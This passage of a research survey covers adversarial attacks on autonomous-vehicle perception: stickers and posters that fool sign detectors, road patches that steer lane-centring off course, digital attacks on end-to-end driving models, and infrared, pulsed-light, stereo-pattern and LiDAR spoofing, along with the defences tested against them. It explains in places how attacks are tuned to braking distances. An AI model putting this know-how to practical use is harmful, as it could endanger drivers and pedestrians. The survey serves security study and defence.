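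Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. Two months later, three of them (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had fooled the same two detectors with physical objects, although their method needed large perturbations. Eykholt's group also extended its method to YOLO. Both sides could claim some support, since detectors can be attacked but the changes have to be much larger than those in photographs.

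### Tests on commercial cars

A carmaker's sign recognition is a black box to outsiders, and it may combine many frames before it shows a sign to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using printed signs that consistently fooled one production car in real driving. The perturbations were tailored to speed-limit signs to make the changes less noticeable.

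The next year, security researchers used stickers to make a camera from Mobileye, a major supplier of driver-assistance systems, misread a speed limit of 35 miles an hour as 85. Mobileye told CBS News that the sign could also mislead human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone. It told Gizmodo that "we do not consider this an adversarial attack" because people could misread the sign too. This objection is sound for any sign that people do read as 85, because the camera and the person then make the same mistake. Gizmodo accepts that it may apply to the stickers that obscured the number, but not necessarily to the others. In the researchers' very limited test of a newer Mobileye camera, the same attack failed.

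Results from one car are weak evidence about others. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented what their university calls the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer vehicle brands (UC Irvine, 2025). They tested three representative attack designs from earlier research, some meant to hide a real sign and others to make the car detect one that is not there. The attacks hid signs from some vehicles and produced false signs in others, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had led them to expect. High success rates on laboratory models therefore do not reliably carry over to the systems in cars.

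One likely reason is a feature called spatial memorisation, which is common in commercial systems. Once the system has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign's position and keeps it in force even if later frames miss it. To hide a sign, the attacker must then fool every frame in which the system might otherwise recognise it. To create a false sign, one moment of recognition may be enough. If an attack has the same independent chance p of working on each of n frames, the two probabilities are

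hiding a sign: pⁿ
creating a false one: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If frames were independent, an attack that hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames would hide it throughout a 20-frame sequence only 12 per cent of the time, while an attack that produces a false sign in just 10 per cent of frames would do so at least once in the sequence 88 per cent of the time. Successive frames look alike, so failures tend to cluster and real results will be less extreme, but longer sequences still make hiding a sign harder and faking one easier.

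Memory also changes the meaning of older results. Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in July 2017, stickers that fool 85 per cent of frames would succeed. A system with memory, however, could store the stop sign after a single correct reading among the other 15 per cent. Wang's team devised new measures of success that account for memory, and some of the results contradict claims in earlier papers. Wang told UC Irvine that memory makes it harder to hide a sign but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

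### Pictures that cars read as signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares authors with Wang's study, concentrated on false signs. The researchers used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or a logo but that a detector labels as a particular traffic sign. The attacker adds a new object instead of slightly changing an existing one, and so does not have to touch a real sign. The attack's success depends on people not seeing the poster as a sign.

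They optimised the posters against one version of YOLO and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table shows the share of video frames in which that detector reported the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Success also depended on distance when the researchers tried the stop-sign poster on other detectors. An older version of YOLO detected a stop sign in every frame within 10 metres, but in only 17 per cent of frames between 25 and 30 metres. The frames at close range may still be enough for a system that stores the signs it detects.

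Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars of different brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each set-up. They moved the cars away between runs to clear any remembered signs. The dashboard or central screen showed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs, although the researchers had no access to either system's model. The attack succeeded far more often than those in Wang's survey, but the test covered only two systems and two kinds of sign, a speed limit and a children-crossing warning. The result concerns what the display showed, not whether the car braked.

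The posters did less well with people. Of 121 participants, only 41 per cent thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, though just 21 per cent thought it contained a real traffic sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. Images from an earlier method, which kept the word "STOP", looked more natural, with 63 per cent judging them likely to appear in daily life. But 68 per cent took them for real stop signs, as the machine did.

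Part of the explanation is that people and detectors rely on different features. Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature removed and tested how often 100 people and the detector still recognised them. Without the text, people recognised 19 per cent of the signs and the detector 82 per cent. Without the usual shape, people recognised 35 per cent and the detector 62 per cent. People relied most on the word, while the detector relied more on shape and colour.

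### Defences for sign recognition

Some defences detect and remove suspicious patches in an image. Ma and colleagues tested three against their posters. One cut the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, the lowest of the three, but also cut detection of genuine signs to 4 per cent, which would make it useless in a car. Another kept detection of genuine signs at 97 per cent, but the attack still succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Natural-looking pictures are hard to filter out because they lack the noisy texture that such defences rely on.

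Training can make classifiers more resistant to stickers on real signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to train small sign classifiers with help from larger models that link pictures and text. The researchers attached printed patches, made with the method of Eykholt's group, to a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.8 and 4.6 metres. Four classifiers trained with the new method recognised the sign in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 without it. The test was very small, and the patches were designed to fool other models, so an attacker with access to the defended classifiers might do better.

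A certified defence instead proves that no patch up to a given size can change the label. One such method, PatchCleanser, classifies copies of a picture with one or two areas masked. It places the masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. If the classifier gives the right label for every possible pair of masks, the proof holds for that picture. Road signs are a hard case because a mask large enough to cover a patch may also cover the number on a speed-limit sign.

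In November 2026, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* reported that PatchCleanser with ordinary classifiers could certify only 1.7–4.8 per cent of test images from a collection of German signs. Training the classifiers to cope with masks raised this to 53.5–60.0 per cent. Accuracy against actual adversarial patches rose from 72.8–74.6 to 80.9–85.7 per cent. The certified figure is lower because it counts only images for which the proof shows that no patch can cause a misclassification, while accuracy was measured only against the patches the researchers tried. The proof applies to classifying real signs, so it does not cover a poster that a detector mistakes for a sign.

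## Attacks judged by where the car goes

Most of the road-sign studies measured component-level success, which is how often a model misread a picture. The safety of people on the road depends on system-level success, which is whether the car runs the stop sign or leaves its lane. Several stages of software between the model's output and the car's movement can cancel an error or amplify it.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

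Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, divide driving software into perception, planning and control. In a conventional design, the work on each camera frame runs as follows:

1. A detector finds the objects in the frame.
2. A tracker links detections from successive frames and keeps a record, or track, of each object.
3. A planner chooses a path and a speed.
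4. A controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The model's decisions move the car, which changes what the camera sees next. Engineers call this a closed loop. A test on recorded video is open-loop, because the video stays the same whatever the model decides.

An error in one frame may have no effect, mainly because of the tracker. It typically starts a track only after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. The open-source system Autoware.AI deletes a track after 5 misses, and one tracker from the research literature does so after 40. Until the track is deleted, the planner still treats the object as present.

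Some cars remember signs, and their trackers drop a sign only after a set number of consecutive misses. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with an independent probability of 0.9, the earlier calculation gives it a 0.12 chance of hiding the sign for the next 20 frames, which would defeat a tracker with a limit of 20 misses. The chance is 0.59 for a limit of 5 misses and 0.015 for a limit of 40. A long approach gives the attacker more opportunities, and over 60 frames the chance of at least one run of 20 misses rises to about 0.55.

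Real frames are not independent. Successive frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster. For a given average miss rate, clustering makes long runs of misses more likely, which helps an attacker hide a sign. In the extreme case, the detector misses every frame in nine approaches out of ten, and the chance of 20 misses in a row rises from 0.12 to 0.9. But detections cluster too, often at close range, where the sign is large. If they cluster in the last stretch where the car can still brake, the attack fails even if it worked well farther away.

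### Stop signs that the detector misses and the car obeys

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car run it. Some of them also worked on the later tests of commercial sign recognition described above. The team printed full-sized signs with adversarial patches from earlier research, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. The simulated car approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

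The researchers tested five pairings of attack and detector. The attacks hid the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, averaged over the distance bands, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The attack raised the rate at which YOLOv2 missed the sign by only 5 percentage points, from 66 to 71 per cent. YOLOv2 is an old detector that could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres.

The other attacks failed mainly because they worked at the wrong distances. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

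v² / (2a)

to stop. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) and a hard deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres. To cause a violation, the attack must make the tracker drop the sign before the car gets that close. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 53 per cent of frames overall but in only about 10 per cent of those between 15 and 20 metres.

This simulation deleted detections independently, which may understate long streaks of misses. That probably matters little for the YOLOv3 attack, since the detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames just before the braking point. The assumption about braking matters more. At 35 miles an hour, one of the attacks caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, but caused them in up to half the runs when it braked at 3.4. The gentler stop takes 36 metres, a distance at which the detector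 was much easier to fool.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's approach to the sign. Earlier attackers had optimised their patches for all sign sizes equally, but at a steady speed a camera takes most of its pictures while the sign is far away and small. The number of frames in which the sign appears at a width of s pixels is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 50 pixels is four times as common as a width of 100. The new attacks sampled sizes in these proportions. They also ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector could not yet detect the sign. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign. RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt's group, and FTE is a later attack.

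| Attack and detector | Speed (miles an hour) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

Averaged over the three pairings, the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose only from 55 to 74 per cent, while the violation rate rose from zero to about 72 per cent. Most of the gain came from the distances that matter for braking, where the miss rate rose from 31 to 69 per cent.

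Attacks designed for a detector alone can still be harmful. The researchers also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern from earlier work. The car hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs on average with the original pattern, and in 82 per cent with a redesigned one.

### A dirty patch on the road

A car must make a new steering decision many times a second, whereas responding to a stop sign takes only one correct decision. Automated lane centring, which many production cars offer, finds the lane lines in the camera image, plans a path midway between them and steers along it. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied whether a white-box attack using a pattern on the road surface could steer such a car out of its lane before the driver reacted. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source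 driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models.

The attack disguises the perturbation as an ordinary road repair. The patch is the colour of asphalt, 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. Its pattern imitates dirt and pale stains, so it contains only shades of grey and covers at most half the patch. The real lane lines continue across the patch unchanged, and the stains must stay darker than the lines. A driver can see the patch but has no obvious reason to worry about it.

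One fooled frame hardly moves the car. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering wheel can turn, to 1.25 degrees between one camera frame and the next. At 45 miles an hour, that shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. If every frame pushes the same way, however, the steering angle keeps growing and the car keeps the sideways speed it has already gained. For small angles, the shift after n frames is then roughly

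0.3 × (1² + 2² + … + n²) millimetres.

After 19 frames, or just under a second, this comes to 741 millimetres. A tracker would filter out such errors in the stop-sign case, but here they build on one another.

Each steering error also changes what the next picture shows, so the attacker cannot optimise against a fixed video. Driving the road again for each of thousands of optimisation steps would be impractical. Sato and colleagues instead started from one recorded drive and simulated the loop:

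1. Convert the camera picture into a view from above and insert the patch.
2. Shift and rotate that view to match the car's current simulated position.
3. Convert it back into a camera picture and let OpenPilot choose a steering angle.
4. Use a simple model of the car's motion to calculate its next position, and repeat with the next frame.

The steering calculation has no usable gradient, so the attack instead maximises the sideways bend in the car's planned path. It also penalises the strength of the stains.

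The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car drifted far enough to cross the lane line within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time to a hazard. A car centred in its lane had to drift 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. They used 40 recorded clips, half from each kind of road, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each clip. The table gives the results for three strengths of stain.

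| Stains | Average change per pixel value | Success | Average time to leave the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 5 levels | 97.5% | 0.90 seconds |
| Medium | 8 levels | 100% | 0.89 seconds |
| Strong | 18 levels | 100% | 0.89 seconds |

These times are close to the shortest the steering allows, so the patch must have fooled the system in almost every frame. Even a driver who noticed the first movement would usually react too late, unless the patch had already made them suspicious.

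Sato and colleagues therefore tested the disguise on 100 people. For faint and medium stains, fewer than 15 per cent decided to take over 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, about the same as for a clean patch. For strong stains, fewer than 25 per cent decided to take over before the attack began to work. This test is more relevant than asking whether people can see the change, because the driver's decision to take over would stop the attack.

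In a more detailed driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The researchers also replayed a computed attack inside a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even though its automatic emergency braking was on. The real-car trials show that wrong steering commands can cause a collision, but the researchers did not test a full-sized patch on the road in them.

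### The distance to the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control depends on an estimate of the distance to the car ahead. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on the network that makes this estimate in OpenPilot. The attacks altered only the part of each recorded frame that showed the car ahead, and the paper compares the network's estimates for the altered and clean video.

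| Attack | 0–20 metres | 20–40 metres | 40–60 metres | 60–80 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |

The figures are average errors in metres, and a positive error means the car ahead seems farther away. Auto-PGD is the version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. At close range, its average error would make a car 15 metres away appear about 50 metres away. Nearby cars fill more of the picture, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. CAP-Attack did almost as well. It is designed to run while the car is moving, and it carries its perturbation over from one frame to the next.

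An error of 34 metres could plausibly make a car accelerate towards the one in front, but the distance estimates did not control a car in the experiment. Chen and colleagues also do not state by how many brightness levels the attacks could change each pixel, so their results cannot be compared with those for photographs under a fixed limit on that change.

The next table shows the errors that remained under Auto-PGD with each defence. Median blurring replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Randomisation resizes the picture, pads it or adds noise to it. Reduced bit depth stores brightness in coarser steps. Adversarial training used a mixture of four attacks. Diffusion repair uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean picture.

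| Defence | 0–20 metres | 20–40 metres | 40–60 metres | 60–80 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Reduced bit depth | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Adversarial training | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Diffusion repair | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

Randomisation nearly removes the error at close range but makes distant cars seem much too near, which could cause needless braking. Distant cars seem too near even when the only attack is weak random noise, so the defence itself causes that error. Diffusion repair has smaller side effects but takes 1 to 2 seconds per picture. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 to 56 metres in that time. The simpler picture-cleaning methods take about 20 milliseconds.

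Adversarial training adds no delay and gives the best balance in the table. The retrained network did badly in one case, though, underestimating distances of 60 to 80 metres by 43 metres on average when the pictures contained random noise. The researchers tested it on pictures altered in advance, so, as with photographs, an attacker who computed new perturbations against the retrained network would probably do more damage.

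Their separate test on stop signs is another reason for caution, because random noise lowered a YOLO detector's accuracy score to 70 per cent, while Auto-PGD lowered it only to 95 per cent. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so either the sizes differed or Auto-PGD was poorly tuned for this task.

### Models that drive directly from pictures

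An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain of separate programs with one trained system that turns camera images into steering and speed, or a path to follow. Some recent models include a language model and can also take instructions such as "turn left ahead". Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that in an end-to-end design, errors in perception can reach the controls with little to stop them.

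Three studies attacked driving models by digitally adding a perturbation to the camera image. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) computes one perturbation for a whole video clip. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make a slightly different version of a frame. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ADvLM, which targets models that also take text. All three assume that the attacker can change any pixel in the camera feed.

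| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Budget | Where tested | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | White-box | 2 levels (simulated video) or 5 (real video) | Recorded clips | Steering off by 3.5° to 29°, speed by 11 to 22 km/h |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | Gradients of the part that processes pictures | 0.03 on the generator's internal values, with no pixel limit | Recorded data and a simulator | Car completed 17% of its route on average, instead of 100% |
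| ADvLM | White-box, or transfer from another model | 0.1 of the brightness range, about 25 levels | Recorded data, a simulator and a test vehicle | Vehicle left its course in 7 of 10 runs, instead of none |

UniAda has the smallest budget and the least direct evidence about driving. For each control, steering or speed, it lowers the loss

(1/β) × exp(−d × (new output − original output) / β),

where d is +1 or −1 depending on which way the attacker wants to push the output, and β sets how sharply the loss changes. It adds up the losses over all frames in the clip and gives more weight to whichever control is lagging behind. With a budget of 2 levels, it changed the steering of two models trained in a simulator by 29 and 26 degrees on average. The fast gradient sign method managed about 1 degree.

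On real video, UniAda changed the steering of a third model by only 3.5 degrees. That model also uses a record of how the scene is moving, which the attack did not alter. The 14 clips had only 15 to 66 frames each, and the researchers tested each perturbation on the same frames they had used to compute it. An attacker on the road would have to know in advance what the camera would record. The perturbations also transferred poorly, even between the two simulator models, which have similar designs. Because the video was fixed, the experiment could not test whether a model would correct itself once the car began to drift.

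Zeng and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, in which the model's output steers the car, in the driving simulator CARLA. They attacked SimLingo, which combines an image encoder with a language model. Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten test routes. When they injected an altered image once every ten frames, it completed 17 per cent of the route on average and often left the road or got stuck.

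The car completed even less of its route under other attacks, but that measure can be misleading, because failing to start is less dangerous than driving off the road, which may kill someone. Under Natural Color Fool, the recolouring attack described earlier, SimLingo never set off, so it completed none of the route and its off-road rate was zero. Under Adversarial Flow Matching, its off-road rate was 40 per cent.

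Adversarial Flow Matching takes about 6.7 seconds to make each picture. At 30 frames a second, altering every tenth frame would require a new picture every third of a second, so the method is about twenty times too slow for a moving car. A simulator can be paused while each picture is made. Zeng and colleagues suggest altering only a few frames at critical moments, or printing the patterns in advance, but they tested neither on a road. They also argue that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transfer results give this limited support. Pictures made against the older model TransFuser caused a failure in 47 per cent of cases on SimLingo, but pictures made against SimLingo did so in only 13 per cent of cases on TransFuser.

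The evidence that the changes are invisible comes from automatic measures, as no people judged the pictures. In the simulator, the altered pictures had an LPIPS of 0.075 and an SSIM of 0.956, both better than for any other attack in the comparison. But Natural Color Fool's photographs had scored best on such measures even though viewers ranked them worst.

ADvLM must work despite changes in wording as well as in the view. It uses a language model to rephrase each driving instruction, then optimises one perturbation across the different phrasings and several frames of the scene. On recorded data, the attack lowered the score of DriveLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes, from 57 to 40 out of 100. A perturbation transferred from another model lowered it only to 49. In CARLA, with a different model driving, the score for collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.8 to 3.0.

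The ADvLM study also used a real test vehicle with the instruction "go straight". The vehicle left its intended course in seven of ten runs under attack and in none without the attack. It gave a warning and braked within half a second in only two of those seven runs. The researchers added the noise to the camera's signal, so the attack was not a physical one. The noise budget of about 25 levels is also larger than the 16 levels at which viewers flagged 42 per cent of attacked photographs.

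A later attack, CAD, works without access to the target model. According to Zeng and colleagues, it uses substitute models to plant misleading content that disrupts the target's reasoning about the scene, instead of adding pixel noise. They consider it slow to compute and limited by differences between the substitutes and the target.

### What a digital attack takes for granted

To change pixels directly, an attacker must get between the camera and the driving model, for example by breaking into the car's computer. The attacker then controls the whole picture, including the sky and other cars. The pattern keeps its exact position in the frame as the car moves, and no printer or lens alters a change of 2 levels in a pixel's value before it reaches the model.

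A roadside attacker needs no access to the car but controls only one surface, faces all the physical constraints described for road signs, and usually has to prepare the pattern before the car arrives. High success rates in digital tests therefore show that a model is sensitive to perturbations, but not that a poster or road patch could exploit that sensitivity.

The two attackers also have different reasons to hide. A driver can see a road patch, and may become suspicious and take the wheel. The driver never sees the altered camera feed, so changes of up to 50 levels are as invisible to that person as changes of up to 2. Keeping the changes small helps only if someone else watches the feed, such as a remote operator, or if software checks it for tampering. An intruder who can rewrite the feed might also be able to freeze it, replace it with another video or interfere with the steering commands,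 none of which requires an adversarial perturbation. These digital attacks are therefore most useful as tests of how a driving model fails, and Zhang, Keung and colleagues describe white-box attacks as mainly useful for checking software.

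## Light and patterns that mislead vehicle sensors

Light and patterns at the roadside can change what a vehicle's sensor records, or the distance it measures, without any access to the car. An intruder who rewrites a camera feed, by contrast, changes the picture after the camera has taken it. Some roadside attacks use signals that people do not sense, much as a language model receives character codes that never show on a screen. Others use light or patterns that people can see but may have no reason to suspect.

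### How the sensors differ from the eye

A camera's sensor measures the light that reaches each pixel through a red, green or blue filter. The sensor's silicon also responds to near-infrared light, just beyond the red that people can see, and the coloured filters let some of it through. Most cameras have an extra filter that blocks infrared, but some vehicle cameras lack one so that they work better at night. A camera also collects light in separate exposures, while the eye blends rapid flashes into a steady glow.

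A stereo pair is two cameras side by side, which record the same object at slightly different positions. Software finds matching points in the two pictures and measures the shift between them:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras / shift in pixels.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres between the cameras, a shift of 10 pixels between their images means the object is 12 metres away. People also compare two views, but they use familiar sizes, perspective and shading as well.

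A LiDAR sends out laser pulses, usually infrared, and times their echoes:

distance = speed of light × return time / 2.

An echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. People have no comparable sense.

### Infrared light on a sign

Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, aimed an infrared laser at real stop and speed-limit signs. A person sees an ordinary sign, but a camera without an infrared filter records a coloured spot, often purple or orange. The camera has recorded real light, and the error occurs when a classifier or detector interprets the image. Like the stickers described earlier, the laser attacks a learned model, but it uses light that people cannot see.

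The researchers chose each spot with a black-box search that used a model's confidence scores and averaged over many simulated views. The search helped most on stop signs. In indoor tests 3 metres from the sign, randomly placed spots fooled four stop-sign models at most 20 per cent of the time, while optimised spots fooled them every time. On speed-limit signs, random spots succeeded 10 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers think the spot stands out better on white than on red.

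The tests used a webcam, a Raspberry Pi camera and two vehicle cameras, one of which had its infrared filter removed. Indoors, the attack's success rate against the sign classifiers was 100 per cent for every combination of camera, classifier and sign except one, where it was 90 per cent. With the equipment used, the attack worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign, but no farther.

Outdoors, a car approached the sign from 12 metres away at up to 13 kilometres an hour. The table shows the share of frames in which each classifier misread the sign at the highest speed.

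| Sign | Classifier's training data | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | American signs (ARTS) | 100% | 91% |
| Stop | German signs (GTSRB) | 85% | 80% |
| Speed limit | American signs (ARTS) | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit | American signs (LISA) | 99% | 100% |

The speeds are low and the distances short for a road, and these classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign. Results on detectors were mixed. The attack on YOLOv3 hid a stop sign at 6 metres, the distance it was computed for, but failed at 4, 5 and 7 metres. Faster R-CNN did not recognise the sign at any of the four distances. Stop-sign attacks had no effect on two other classifier designs, although speed-limit attacks transferred every time.

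A bystander would see nothing unusual on the sign but might notice the laser, which stood only 1.5 metres from the sign in the daylight tests.

An infrared filter would block the attack but worsen night vision, which is why the manufacturer left it out. PatchCleanser, the certified defence described earlier, certified a wrong label in at least a third of cases, counting attacked and unaltered pictures together, again because its masks can hide what is written on a sign. Sato and colleagues propose looking for the false colour and grainy texture that reflected laser light leaves in a picture. Their detector caught 96 per cent of attacked pictures and raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of clean ones. At 30 frames a second, a sign in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames, so a car that checked every frame separately would get about four false alarms per sign.

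### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A single exposure often cannot show both a dark road and bright headlights well, so many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. This technique is called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and the long ones preserve detail in dark areas.

Merging exposures works properly only if the lighting stays the same across all of them. Suppose one exposure is eight times as long as another. A patch of road that registers 100 units of light in the short exposure should register 800 in the long one. If a flash adds 400 units to the long exposure alone, the patch registers 1,200 there, and the two exposures correspond to different brightnesses for the same patch. The merged image then depends on how the camera's software handles the conflict.

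*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of pulsed light on eight cameras. Seven stood indoors in dim light, 2 metres from the lamp. The researchers repeated the tests with a steady light of matched brightness and with random flashing, to separate the effect of timing from that of brightness. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80 per cent darker under the attack than under each alternative.

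| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze security camera | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the Wyze camera, the pulsed light made the typical frame darker than it was with no lamp. The camera also switched on its own night lighting in all ten trials with pulsed light, but in none of the 20 trials with the other two kinds of light. The three cameras in the last row became brighter or lost contrast in places. In the camera without HDR, 27 to 30 per cent of frames darkened by at least half, which complicates the explanation, since strong light can evidently disturb a camera in other ways too.

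Distance and daylight weaken the attack. On the iPhone, the change in brightness at 8 metres was about a fifth of the change at 2 metres. In simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below about 8 per cent in daylight.

The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres in front of it. In 23 per cent of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50 per cent darker than without the attack. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, with glare nearby. Without the attack, OpenPilot's screen showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but under attack it showed neither. Because the car was parked, the test did not measure how it would have driven.

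A bystander would probably see a bright lamp pointed at the car. Only the lamp's effect on the exposures is hidden, so the attack is inconspicuous at best.

HDR had earlier looked like a defence. In the security survey *SoK*, Kühr (2024) used it to weaken attacks that blind a camera with light. The defence against pulsed light compares the exposures before merging and discards one that does not match the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time without false alarms, and it cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. But the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and their prototype added about a tenth of a second per picture, long enough for a typical camera to record three frames.

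Pulsed light interferes with the sensor itself, so retraining the driving model would be a poor substitute for this defence. Training can teach a model to ignore an infrared spot but not to detect a traffic cone that the camera did not record.

An attack can also exploit the way many cameras read out each picture one row at a time. Because of this, a flickering light that looks steady to people can leave stripes in the picture. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use such stripes to cause a sign-recognition model to make mistakes.

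### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

Stereo depth estimates can be wrong even when both cameras work perfectly, because the software can mismatch points between the two pictures. Suppose the object 12 metres away in the earlier example is a fence whose pickets appear 5 pixels apart. Each picket looks like its neighbours, so shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match about as well as the correct shift of 10, and the software may place the fence at 24 or 8 metres. People can make a similar mistake when they stare at repetitive wallpaper, but other clues usually correct it.

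Sara Rampazzi's group, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The test shows that the error can occur with real equipment, but the announcement gives no distances or success rates.

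The fault comes from the method of judging distance, which the conventional algorithms and the AI models share. It cannot lie only in what a model has learned, because the conventional algorithms have no training data. To address this, the researchers changed the conventional software so that it recognises repeated patterns and does not choose a false match. They also changed how the AI models respond to such patterns, and tested both defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

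Researchers disagree about how simple a physical attack can be. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, point out that some earlier attacks altered the left and right images separately, which nobody can do by painting a real surface. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures that worked digitally performed poorly as physical patches. Rampazzi's group reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough for an attack. Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the error each group was trying to cause.

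A bystander can see the pattern. Stripes on a fence look harmless, though a checkerboard projected onto a moving car might attract attention. Rampazzi notes that ordinary surroundings can cause the same error, which makes it a safety problem even without an attacker.

### False echoes in LiDAR

In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker shines laser light at the sensor, which may mistake it for its own echoes. The infrared beam is invisible to people and can add false points, hide real objects or drown out the true measurements. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* describes tests of nine commercial LiDARs that found weaknesses in both first-generation and later models. Members of the same team then studied attacks on vehicles at high speed and long distance in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks Against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*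 and *From Lab to Road* (2025), the second of which also covers detection of the attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier protections could still leave a car unable to detect pedestrians, because jamming turns the measured points into nearly random noise. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full returning light signal instead. An attacker may not need a laser, since Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) deceive LiDAR with mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving*.

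### Whether several sensors protect a vehicle

Many vehicles combine cameras with radar or LiDAR, partly so that one sensor can compensate when another fails. Domeke and colleagues note that pulsed light does not affect radar or LiDAR, which may still detect a pedestrian the camera misses.

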